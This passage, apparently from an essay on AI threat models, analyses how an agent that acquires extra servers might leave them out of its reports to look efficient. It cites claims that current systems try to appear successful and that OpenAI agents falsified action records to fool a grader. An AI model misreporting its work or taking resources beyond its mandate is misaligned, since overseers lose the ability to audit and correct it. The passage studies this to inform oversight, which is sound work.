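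An agent may also hide its expansion to make its work look better. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that current systems often try to appear to have performed well, even at the expense of other objectives. Such an agent could leave the twenty servers out of its report because they would make its work look wasteful. It would then be hiding its expansion thoroughly, even though its drive to expand was slight and unrelated to the hiding. OpenAI's agents were similarly trying to deceive a grader when they falsified records of their actions.

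The signs can also fade without any concealment, such as when an agent stops causing crashes or its work becomes too complicated to check. This explanation best fits an agent with only a slight drive to expand, but it weakens premise 5. An agent that hides nothing will probably answer truthfully when an auditor asks about its servers, and if it cares little about them, it will probably give them back. The growth would then become irreversible only if nobody asked before the provider became unable to run its business without the agent.
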